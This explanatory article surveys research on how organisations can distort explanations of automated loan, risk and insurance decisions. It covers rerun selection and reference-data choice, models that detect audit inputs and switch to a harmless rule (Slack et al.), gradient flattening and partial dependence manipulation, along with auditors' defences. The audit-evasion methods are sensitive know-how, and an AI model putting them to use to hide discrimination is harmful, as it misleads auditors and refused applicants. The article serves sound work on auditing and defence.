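# How organisations can manipulate explanations of their automated decisions: feature attributions and recourse advice

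## What are feature attributions and recourse advice, and why would an organisation distort them?

Many banks score loan applications with a computer model, and some employers sort job candidates the same way. An organisation that rejects someone using such a model may have to explain the decision. Credit law in the United States and data protection law in the European Union both impose roughly this kind of duty. The explanation usually takes one of two forms. A feature attribution is a number for each input, such as income or length of employment, measuring how much it contributed to the decision. Recourse advice is a list of changes that would turn the refusal into an approval.

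In both cases, the organisation that refused the applicant also explains the refusal. It owns or rents the model, chooses the method that produces the explanation, and writes the letter. The applicant sees only the letter. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the organisation who checks its decisions or explanations, may see more, but often only what the organisation provides. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) name three things an applicant might want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change before applying again. A misleading explanation can prevent any of these without changing the decision.

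Firms already use these methods. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's joint survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 81 per cent of those using AI applied some explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, was the most common at 72 per cent, and 64 per cent used the Shapley-based attributions described below. More than half of firms used three or more methods. The survey covers AI in every part of a firm, from fraud detection to IT, so it does not measure how many of these outputs reach refused customers.

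### A loan decision with two inputs

Suppose a bank scores applications on two yes-or-no facts. The income flag is 1 if the applicant earns above a certain line. The postcode flag is 1 if the applicant lives in one of certain districts. The rule is

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{income} - 0.4 \times \text{postcode}$$

and the bank approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant with a low income (0) from a marked district (1) scores −0.4, so the bank refuses.

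Two flags allow only four kinds of applicant, and the bank turns down only this one, the low earner from a marked district. A high earner from a marked district scores 0.2 and passes. A low earner from anywhere else scores exactly 0 and also passes. The refusal depends on both facts, so it is hard to say whether income or postcode caused it, even with the whole formula in view. Real models take dozens or hundreds of inputs and rarely reduce to a line of arithmetic, so organisations use methods that examine the model from the outside, by feeding it cases and recording the scores.

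### How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many altered copies of one applicant's record and runs each through the decision model. It then fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, counting the copies that resemble the original more heavily than the distant ones. The weights of that simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

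$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the decision model, $x$ is the applicant's record, $z$ is an altered copy of that record and $z'$ is the copy's simplified form. $G$ is a family of simple models, and $g$ is one of them. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, for instance the number of inputs with a non-zero weight. The formula selects the simple model that comes closest to the decision model for records near the applicant's, without using too many inputs.

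If LIME worked directly on the two flags in the loan example, with no penalty, it would return 0.6 for income and −0.4 for postcode, because the bank's formula is already linear. With a complicated model, the linear fit holds only near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear even there, no faithful linear explanation may exist.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the work of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a comparison. It takes the gap between the applicant's score and the average score in a set of other cases, the reference data, and divides that gap among the inputs. The division follows a rule that game theorists use to share a joint payoff among players. Reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, note how far each one moves the expected score, and average over every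 possible order of revealing them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, and $S$ is a group of them that does not contain input $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the inputs in $S$ are known and the rest are filled in from the reference data. The bracket is the change in expected score from learning input $i$ after the inputs in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

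Say that half of the bank's reference cases have a high income and a quarter live in a marked district. The average score is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2. Revealing the applicant's low income lowers the expected score from 0.2 to −0.1, and revealing the postcode lowers it again to −0.4. Each step is worth −0.30. The opposite order gives the same two steps, since in a linear model the effect of one input does not depend on the other. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for such models, the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value:

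- income: 0.6 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.30
- postcode: −0.4 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.30

The attributions add up to −0.60, the full change from 0.2 to −0.4. This property, called local accuracy, is one of three that Lundberg and Lee require. The other two are that a missing input gets an attribution of zero, and that an input's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They prove that, for a given $v$, only one way of dividing the change satisfies all three. But $v$ depends on which cases someone put into the reference data.

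LIME would give income a weight of 0.6 and postcode 0.4, while SHAP gives them equal values. Both are correct, because the LIME weights measure how fast the score moves when an input changes, and the SHAP values measure how far this applicant's inputs move the score from the average. The bank's letter might contain just one of these lists, under the heading "main factors", and a lay reader would have no way of knowing which of these things the list measures.

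### Counterfactuals and recourse

A counterfactual explanation skips the question of shares. It describes a similar case that the model would have decided the other way. The example that Wachter and colleagues use is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. To find such a case they search for an altered record $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

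The first term penalises a record whose score misses the desired result $y'$, and raising $\lambda$ forces the search to reach that result. The second term, $d$, keeps the change small by penalising distance from the applicant's own record. By default, Wachter and colleagues calculate $d$ by dividing the change in each input by a measure of how much that input normally varies, then adding up the results.

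The refused applicant in the loan example has two counterfactuals, a higher income or another postcode. Each flips a single flag, so they are equally close if distance is the number of changes. Whoever sets the distance measure can decide which counts as closer. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the choice of measure also matters for ordinary inputs. Based on its own data, one lender might treat an extra year in the job as equivalent to 5,000 dollars of annual income, while a competitor treats it as equivalent to 10,000 dollars. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and their data can't show which scale suits that person's life.

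Advice is useful only if the applicant can follow it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on, such as income, but not age or marital status. Its method finds the smallest permitted change that reverses the decision, or proves that none exists. The applicant can then be given a list of alternatives, such as reducing their credit cards from five to three or cutting their current debt from 3,250 dollars to 1,000, to use the paper's invented example. "Recourse" now commonly refers to the changes themselves, as it does in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021). Recourse cost measures how large those changes are. In principle it represents the applicant's effort, but real effort is hard to measure and differs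 from person to person, so researchers mostly compute a distance between the applicant's original and changed records instead.

Recourse advice can give applicants a working route to approval without explaining why they were refused, as Ustun and colleagues state explicitly. Barocas and colleagues add that because counterfactuals favour what is easiest to change, they might hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race or another fixed trait, and leave applicants believing that the outcome had been in their own hands. In the loan example, "with a higher income you would have been approved" is true, but it omits the postcode, which can stand in for race in a segregated city.

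If the nearest counterfactual changes a protected attribute (a trait on which the law forbids or limits discrimination), then the decision depended on that attribute. When Wachter and colleagues tested a model that predicted law students' grades, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

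### Surrogate models

Attributions and counterfactuals each explain a decision about one applicant. If an auditor wants an account of the whole model, an organisation can offer a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, that imitates the complex one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) treats the linear model that LIME fits around a single case as a local surrogate. The usual test of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same answer as the model it imitates.

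A surrogate can have high fidelity and still omit the features that determine the model's decisions. If income and postcode vary independently in the bank's reference data, the bank refuses one case in eight (0.5 × 0.25). A surrogate that approved everybody would match the model on the other seven, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent, but would use neither income nor postcode. Aïvodji and colleagues coined the word fairwashing for promoting the false impression that a model is fair. They imagine a company that fears an audit, generates many readable surrogates, and shows the auditor whichever one looks fairest.

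### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Early work on these methods was aimed at developers looking for flaws in their models. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94 per cent of held-out messages correctly. The attributions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, nearly always atheist ones. A developer who learns this will want to repair the data. The person producing the explanation and the person reading it both want to find the flaw, and they are often the same person.

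Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this a cooperative context. Examples include debugging, scientific research, and a firm building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Their standard example of an adversarial context is a contested loan refusal, where the applicant may want to show that the decision was discriminatory. The bank expects that any explanation it gives could become evidence against it, so it benefits from an explanation that exposes no weakness and that no one can dispute. It also wants to keep its model accurate. It can achieve both by changing the explanation without changing the decisions.

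Bordt and colleagues argue that repeated dealings keep a bank honest only when the reader can test its explanations and the relationship lasts long enough for a lie to harm the bank. People do learn to trust an expert whose explanations keep proving right, but a refused applicant typically receives a single letter and cannot query the model.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, assume an organisation that wants to deploy a biased model but must first let customers and regulators probe it. If they find the bias, they are unlikely to approve the model. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, add motives other than hiding a model's discrimination. An organisation might give useless advice to people it doesn't want as customers, or recommend whichever change earns it the most money. Their scenarios are imagined, so they show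 what an organisation could gain from manipulation but not how often organisations do it.

The interests of the organisation and the applicant are also only partly opposed. A lender has some reason to help a narrowly rejected applicant become a good customer, and it has legitimate reasons to disclose only part of its model. Barocas and colleagues mention trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the system, and they add that a complete list of inputs would overwhelm most readers. But a short explanation has to leave things out, and at present the organisation decides what to omit. In their view, it at best chooses paternalistically on the applicant's behalf and at worst chooses in its own interest.

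Financial supervisors recognise both the uses and the weaknesses of explanations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes explanations as a way to hold firms accountable and avoid discriminatory decisions, but lists inaccuracy, instability and susceptibility to misleading explanations among the weaknesses of current techniques. The international guidance for insurance supervisors that it summarises nevertheless suggests that insurers could be allowed to use complex AI if they use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and the limits of those tools are acknowledged.

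### What the organisation controls

An organisation can influence an explanation at four points.

- It controls the model. Several models can fit the same data about equally well and still yield different attributions. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on the same diabetes data. The two agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet the SHAP values differed even for a patient about whom they agreed. An organisation can also go further and build a model specifically to produce harmless-looking attributions.
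- It controls the data and settings of the explanation method. For LIME these include the number of altered copies and how quickly their weight falls with distance. For SHAP the main item is the reference data.
- It controls the choice of surrogate, including what kind of simple model to use, how complex to let it become, and which of several candidates to publish.
- It controls the advice. It decides which inputs the search for counterfactuals may touch and which of the results to send. Goethals and colleagues observe that DiCE, a widely used counterfactual program, accepts a list of inputs that it may vary. If the operator leaves demographic traits off that list, no counterfactual will ever point to them.

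One organisation does not always hold all of these powers. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey, and a bank that rents its model may be unable to alter it. Goethals and colleagues concentrate on the explanation stage because whoever runs the explanation software can change the explanation without altering the model or its training data.

### Manipulation, convenience and honest error

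An organisation can give a misleading explanation without intending to mislead. In the same survey, 46 per cent of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34 per cent claimed to understand it fully. A firm with only a partial understanding can send out a poor explanation because it kept a default setting or misread what the numbers measure. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers, when explanations disagreed, chose between them by arbitrary rules of thumb such as personal preference.

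An organisation makes a convenient choice when it knows that several defensible explanations exist and picks the one that suits it. For example, LIME generates its altered copies at random, so repeated runs can give different weights, and an operator could rerun it until the postcode drops down the list. Goethals and colleagues focus mainly on this kind of selection. The explanation the applicant receives is still technically correct, which is partly why it is hard to challenge. Deliberate manipulation in the stronger sense means altering a model so that its attributions conceal what drives its decisions, or inventing the explanation.

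The bank could come to tell the refused applicant "your income was too low" in any of these ways. Its software might have excluded postcodes by default. A manager might have seen both counterfactuals and chosen the one that raised no questions about the neighbourhood. Or the bank might have rebuilt its model to keep the postcode out of every attribution. According to Bordt and colleagues, an auditor with the source code could in principle discover the rebuilt model, but would find it much harder to argue that the bank should have chosen one reasonable model or setting over another.

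## Can a model that decides by race look as if it ignores race?

A model that decides by race can look as if it ignores race if whoever checks it relies on LIME or SHAP in their usual form. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. An organisation can therefore build a model that applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to records that look artificial, so that the explanation describes the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* with models that decided only by race or sex.

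### Why the artificial cases stand out

LIME alters a record by adding random noise to each input separately, so a defendant aged 22 with one previous conviction may become someone aged 22.7 with 0.4 of a conviction. SHAP's artificial cases are less obviously odd because it fills in the unknown inputs from the reference data, so each value may be ordinary even when the combination is not. *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a dataset of houses. If SHAP keeps the size of a large house and fills in the price from the reference data, some of its artificial houses will be large and very cheap.

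This is hard to avoid because, to measure an input's effect, an explanation method has to change it while holding the others fixed. In most data the inputs are correlated, so changing one alone produces unusual records, and the model can score those records in any way without changing its ordinary decisions.

Slack and colleagues first checked how different the two kinds of record were. They mixed real criminal justice records with LIME's altered copies and compressed each record to two numbers, so that they could plot them all on a page. The real and artificial records formed visibly different clouds. They then built models with three parts: a biased rule $f$, a harmless rule $\psi$ and a classifier that guesses whether a record is real. The combined model $e$ works like this:

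$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

LIME and SHAP still correctly summarise such a model's scores on artificial cases, and those scores do follow the harmless rule. The "Dieselgate" in the title of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's paper refers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engine software detected emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during them.

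### Three datasets and a decoy

The experiments used three public datasets, with a different biased rule for each. The COMPAS dataset, named after a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, about half of them African American. Its rule labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, including the white share of each population, and its rule used only the community's racial make-up. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, 69 per cent of them men, and its rule used only the applicant's sex.

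The harmless rule had to use some other input as a decoy. Slack and colleagues added a column of random zeros and ones to COMPAS and to Communities and Crime. In German Credit they used an existing input, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They built the models on nine tenths of each dataset and produced explanations for the remaining tenth, so the German Credit results are based on 100 people.

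When the biased rule ran on its own, both methods ranked race or sex as the most important input. The table shows how often race or sex no longer ranked first with the combined model, and how often that model still gave the same answer as the biased rule on real cases.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or sex loses first place: LIME, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
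| Race or sex loses first place: SHAP, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Race loses first place: SHAP, two decoys | 67% | 71% | not tried |
| Same decisions as the biased rule: model built against LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decisions as the biased rule: model built against SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

In one LIME explanation from COMPAS, race had a weight of −0.42 before the manipulation and the other inputs had none. Afterwards, race had a weight of 0 and the decoy had a weight of 0.42. In a comparable SHAP example, the attribution to race shrank considerably but did not disappear.

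The manipulation worked less well against SHAP when the harmless rule used two decoys. Slack and colleagues trace this to local accuracy, which requires SHAP's attributions to add up to a fixed total. Suppose the total is 0.5 and the manipulation leaves 0.2 of it on race. A single decoy can take the remaining 0.3 and rank above race, but two decoys that share it equally get 0.15 each, so race ranks first again even though its attribution is unchanged. LIME's weights have no required total, and under LIME the two decoys ranked first and second in nearly every case. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) again reports complete success against LIME on COMPAS with either one decoy or two.

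Other researchers have found the same pattern. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reran the COMPAS experiment, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the models for all three datasets and measured how well the classifier separated real records from artificial ones. Averaged over the two kinds of record, it was right 99 per cent of the time for LIME's cases but only 71 to 85 per cent for SHAP's. The lower accuracy on SHAP's cases probably explains much of the difference between the two methods.

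The classifier's quality also affects how well race can be hidden. Slack and colleagues tested classifiers of varying quality on COMPAS, measuring each by its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Race stayed in LIME's explanations until the score approached 0.8, then dropped out almost entirely. In SHAP's explanations, race started to become less prominent at about 0.45, but the decline was gradual, and hiding race completely required a very accurate classifier.

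An auditor gains little by adjusting the settings of either method. Slack and colleagues changed the size of LIME's neighbourhood and its distance measure, and summarised SHAP's reference data by 5 or 15 typical cases instead of 10. The manipulation worked equally well each time. Switching methods was more useful, because models built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An organisation therefore has to know or guess which method the auditor will use. An auditor who runs both and gets sharply different results for race has a reason to look further.

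### Did the decisions stay the same?

Slack and colleagues say they wanted a model that behaves exactly like the biased one on real cases. They achieved this against LIME but not against SHAP. They call the models they used against SHAP "slightly less effective", which is generous because one of them changed a quarter of its decisions.

Decisions change when the classifier mistakes a real case for an artificial one, because the harmless rule then decides the outcome. In Communities and Crime the harmless rule was random, so it would agree with the biased rule about half the time. If a quarter of the decisions changed, the classifier must have misread about half of the real communities. By the same reasoning, it misread nearly a fifth of the COMPAS defendants. Carmichael and Scheirer's versions agreed with the biased rule on 91 to 93 per cent of decisions in COMPAS, 83 per cent in German Credit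 and 97 to 99 per cent in Communities and Crime, so the many changed decisions on that last dataset may reflect details of how the original attack was built. Even so, hiding from SHAP usually changed some decisions. A bank that hid its bias this way would decide some loans by an irrelevant input, and would discriminate less consistently than it intended.

The models are artificial. Slack and colleagues had good reason to make them depend on one input, since the correct explanation is then known. But if a model labelled every member of one group high-risk and nobody else, an auditor could detect this by comparing outcomes between the groups, without any explanation method. A real lender's model would combine many inputs. It would be more likely to use a stand-in such as postcode than race itself, and might change only some decisions because of it. The experiments don't show how well the method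 hides a modest effect of that kind. A column of random numbers would also look suspicious to an auditor who asked why the bank collects it, though the German Credit results suggest that an ordinary loan input works almost as well.

### Flat slopes

An organisation can also hide a model's use of an input without a classifier for artificial cases. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) further trained working neural networks with a penalty for reacting to small changes in a sensitive feature. Many explanation methods measure this reaction by estimating the slope of the model around one person, and they give the feature little importance if the slope is close to zero.

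A feature can have a large effect on a model's output even where the slope is flat, just as a staircase rises although each step is level. For a feature with two values, such as sex in these datasets, the effect that matters is the change in output from one value to the other. A network's output can be flat around both values and still differ between men and women.

Dimanov and colleagues tested ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, drawn from four datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, and features such as age, race, sex and marital status. They trained each network against one measure of slope, but the effect carried over to all six explanation methods they tried, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On a dataset about adult incomes, SHAP ranked sex among the five most important inputs for about 3,800 people before the retraining and for practically nobody afterwards.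 With LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29. The result also held for people whose records were not used in the training. Slack and colleagues had to build a separate model against each explanation method, so Dimanov and colleagues' approach would suit an organisation that could not predict which method an auditor would use.

The retraining also changed between 7 and 19 per cent of the decisions on new cases and lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. Some networks treated the groups more equally than before and others less equally, depending on the feature and the definition of fairness. The experiments therefore show that a sensitive feature can disappear from the attributions, but they do not show that the original discrimination always remains. However, the retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the feature fixed at a single value, which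 suggests that they still used it.

Even a correct attribution of zero would be weak evidence of fairness. Dimanov and colleagues construct an example with five people and a model that ignores sex. The model's one mistake is to deny the only woman a good outcome she deserved, while both deserving men get theirs. Judged by how often deserving people of each sex get good outcomes, the model is as unfair to women as possible, yet an accurate explanation would give sex no weight.

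### Partial dependence plots in insurance

Unlike LIME and SHAP, a partial dependence plot describes a whole model: how its average prediction changes with one input across all cases. To draw one for age, an analyst sets everybody's age to 20, leaves their other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. The analyst then repeats this with 21, 22 and so on. In symbols, the height of the curve at the value $v$ of input $j$ is

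$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for all the inputs of person $i$ except $j$, and $n$ is the number of people. A flat curve seems to mean that the input makes no difference.

Setting everybody's age to 20 creates implausible records, such as drivers of 20 who have held a licence for 40 years. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) extends the method of Slack and colleagues to exploit such records. The manipulated model keeps the original predictions for plausible people and gives implausible ones whatever values produce the desired average. Suppose an insurer's model predicts 0.20 claims a year for plausible 20-year-olds, and the insurer wants the curve of average predictions to show 0.12 at that age without changing what real 20-year-olds pay. If 60 per cent of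 the records look plausible with age set to 20, the predictions for the other 40 per cent must average zero, because 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

Xin and colleagues report that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, expects insurers that price with tree-based models to submit plots relating each input to the predicted outcome, and has suggested partial dependence plots for this. The experiment is therefore closer to existing practice than an imagined SHAP audit.

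The main test used French motor insurance data with 100,000 records and a model that predicted the number of claims from 14 inputs. One altered model produced nearly flat curves for both the driver's age and the vehicle's value on data held back from training. Driver's age suits the method because it is closely tied to how long someone has held a licence (a correlation of 0.92), so the plot contains many impossible drivers. But the method also worked for age and race on COMPAS, where age's correlation with any other input is at most 0.58 in absolute value. In a simulation, many weak links between inputs were enough for the method to work. As with SHAP, there was a trade-off, because the more records the model treated as implausible, the flatter the curve became and the more real predictions changed. Unlike altered reference data, this manipulation is in the model, so an auditor who inspects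 the data will find nothing wrong with it.

An alternative plot averages only over people who have the age in question. This avoids impossible drivers, but if young drivers also tend to have new licences, the curve for age will include the effect of the licence and can slope even when the model ignores age. When inputs are closely linked, it is difficult for an auditor to consider only realistic people and also isolate the effect of one input.

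### Better artificial cases, or better checks on the answers

One way to repair LIME and SHAP is to make their artificial cases harder to recognise. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the usual sampling with data generators, programs that learn which values go together in the training data and produce new records with similar combinations. In the housing example, most of the artificial houses near a large, expensive house would also be large and expensive.

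Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested three generators on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used. They assumed that the organisation had the same generators and could train its manipulated models on their output, and they tested every combination of the explainer's generator and the organisation's. On COMPAS and German Credit, two of the generators improved LIME considerably, so that it again ranked race or sex first in many of the cases where ordinary LIME had not. The third made LIME less reliable, which they attributed to poorly chosen settings. SHAP improved less than LIME. It still combines the applicant's own values with generated ones, and the mixture can be unrealistic even if both sources are good.

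None of the generators protected LIME from manipulation on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 100 inputs. Many of these are shares of the same population and have to add up to a whole. According to Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, the generators probably failed to reproduce these relations, while the classifier in the manipulated model could learn to detect records that broke them. Large commercial datasets often contain such linked inputs, so this failure may matter more in practice than the two successes.

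An older method called IME did well without any repair. It also estimates Shapley values, but it samples real values from the data and averages the resulting changes in the score, without fitting a linear model. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend it for sensitive uses, although it is slower. On COMPAS, they also varied the probability threshold for classifying a record as real, which determined when the manipulated model applied the biased rule. With a higher threshold, the explanations exposed the bias in fewer cases, but they thought the best generator still exposed enough to alert a regulator, since a few cases naming race would be sufficient. That is true only if models that ignore race rarely produce such cases by accident, and linked inputs make such accidents more likely.

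Realistic sampling requires the training data, or something very close to it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to it. The generators also changed LIME's explanations of unmanipulated models considerably, but barely changed those of SHAP and IME. Carmichael and Scheirer describe another repair, a variant of LIME that relies on experts to list which combinations of inputs are possible and works only with inputs that take separate values, such as categories.

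Carmichael and Scheirer themselves left the artificial cases as they were and examined the model's answers to them. If a model uses one rule for everybody, its answer for an artificial record should usually agree with its answers for similar real people. If it switches rules, many answers will clash with those of the neighbours. The auditor therefore collects some real records, runs them through the model and gives every answer a score:

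$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to nearby real cases that received the same answer, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those that received the opposite answer. If these distances are 1 and 3, the answer scores 0.75 and fits its surroundings. If they are 3 and 1, it scores 0.25 and looks suspicious. The auditor then compares the artificial cases' scores with those of real cases. A large gap suggests that the model is switching rules.

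On the same three datasets, this detected every manipulated model without flagging an honest one, but only with a suitable alarm level. For SHAP, the gap was never above 0.00 for the honest models and never below 0.12 for the manipulated ones. For LIME, the largest gap for an honest model was 0.11 and the smallest for a manipulated one was 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer could set the alarm level between these values because they knew which models were manipulated. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know that. The honest models in this test were also very simple rules. A complicated but honest model may often treat close neighbours differently, which would increase its gap.

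An auditor can also use the same scores to repair an individual explanation, by discarding suspicious artificial cases and generating new ones until enough remain. On German Credit, Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well SHAP's ranking of inputs matched the inputs the model used. The correlation was 0.24 before the manipulation, 0.12 after it and 0.27 with the repair. On COMPAS, the repair made race prominent in the explanations again.

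This defence needs only the model's final yes or no, plus real cases that the auditor can collect independently. It requires extra queries, which can be slow or expensive, although on COMPAS about a thousand artificial cases gave a stable result. It has been tested only against the original manipulation by Slack and colleagues. The organisation in Carmichael and Scheirer's set-up does not know which explanation method the auditor uses, and it does not try to pass the neighbour test. An organisation that knew of the test could choose a harmless rule that mostly agreed with the biased one for similar people. It could then hide less of the bias, but nobody has measured how much it could still hide.

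SHLIME, proposed by Chauhan and colleagues, combines the two standard methods by multiplying each input's LIME weight by its SHAP value. The rationale is that LIME stays accurate against a mediocre classifier but fails abruptly as the classifier improves, while SHAP loses accuracy earlier but more slowly. On COMPAS, the only dataset they tried, the combined explanations stayed more than 80 per cent accurate until the classifier's F1 score reached about 0.75, then gradually became less accurate.

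Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores has serious drawbacks. In the loan example from the previous section, LIME gave income 0.6 and postcode −0.4, and SHAP gave each −0.30. The products are −0.18 for income and +0.12 for postcode, so the postcode appears to have helped an applicant whom it hurt. If either method gives an input zero, the product is also zero. A model that reduced LIME's weight on race from −0.42 to 0 would therefore remove race from SHLIME too, even if SHAP still ranked it first. An auditor would do better to read the two lists side by side. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they built no manipulation aimed at SHLIME, which makes a fair comparison with LIME and SHAP impossible. They also did not test how well it explains models that aren't built to deceive.

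### Explanations from past decisions alone

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, do without artificial cases. Their method works from a record of decisions that the model has already made about real people. It asks how much knowing one fact about a person should change a guess about the decision. It fits a single formula to the whole record:

$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr)$$

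$C(x)$ is the model's decision about person $x$, and $J$ is the set of known inputs. $G$ is the starting guess when nothing is known, $f_j(x_j)$ is the importance of input $j$ for this person, and $F$ turns the total into a probability. The program hides inputs at random while fitting the formula, so the guess has to be reasonable however many inputs are missing.

The loan example shows roughly what a method of this kind would produce. If past applicants resembled the reference data, the bank refused one in eight overall, a quarter of those with low incomes and half of those from marked districts. Learning an applicant's postcode therefore changes a guess about the bank's decision more than learning their income, so the method should rank postcode first, which neither LIME nor SHAP did.

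The record contains no artificial cases, so a model gains nothing by behaving well only on them. Rawal and colleagues recreated the manipulated models for COMPAS, Communities and Crime and German Credit in ten experiments, five with models built against LIME and five against SHAP. Rule of Thumb ranked race or sex first for more than 89 per cent of people in every experiment, and for everyone in six. LIME and SHAP did so for at most 5 per cent, with one exception. Those LIME and SHAP figures look too low, because in the original work SHAP still ranked race first in 33 per cent of COMPAS cases and 29 per cent of Communities and Crime cases when there were two decoys. Rule of Thumb clearly does better on these models, but the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

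The method is also fast. It took under half a second to explain the decisions on 100 German Credit applicants, compared with 32 seconds for SHAP. It needs no new queries to the model, but it does need a sufficiently large set of past decisions and the facts about each person. A refused applicant has no such record, so this method, like the other repairs, is a tool for auditors.

The main weakness of Rule of Thumb is that it can assign importance to facts the model never received, because an input can predict a decision without having any part in it. In a segregated city, for example, race would help to predict the refusals of a bank that looked only at postcodes. An auditor looking for unequal treatment may welcome this, but it could mislead an applicant who wants to know which facts the bank used. The formula also adds up each input's contribution separately, so it can miss inputs that matter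 only in combination. If a model approved people whenever two unrelated flags matched, and each flag was on for half of them, neither flag alone would help to predict the decision.

Rawal and colleagues call their method, Rule of Thumb, invulnerable to adversarial attacks, but the models they tested were all built to fool LIME or SHAP. An organisation that knew an auditor would use Rule of Thumb would have to change its real decisions or tamper with the record of them to fool it. Tampering may be the easier option if the organisation supplies the record itself. The auditor would then need independent data on past decisions, or some proof that the stated model produced the recorded ones.

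## Can an attribution be changed without touching the model?

An organisation can change a SHAP attribution without touching the model, because SHAP compares the applicant with other people and someone has to choose those people. In the loan example, a quarter of the reference cases lived in a marked district, and SHAP gave the refused applicant −0.30 for income and −0.30 for postcode. Suppose the bank switches to reference data in which three quarters of the cases live in marked districts and half still have a high income. The same calculation now gives:

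- income: 0.6 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.30
- postcode: −0.4 × (1 − 0.75) = −0.10

The applicant still scores −0.4 and the bank still refuses, but income now seems to matter three times as much as the postcode. If every reference case came from a marked district, the postcode's attribution would be zero.

Both calculations are correct. Living in a marked district explains less of the difference between the applicant and the reference cases when most of those cases also live in marked districts. The total also shrinks, from −0.60 to −0.40, because the new reference cases have an average score of 0 instead of 0.2. An auditor who knew the average score of the bank's real applicants could notice that it doesn't match the average of the reference cases.

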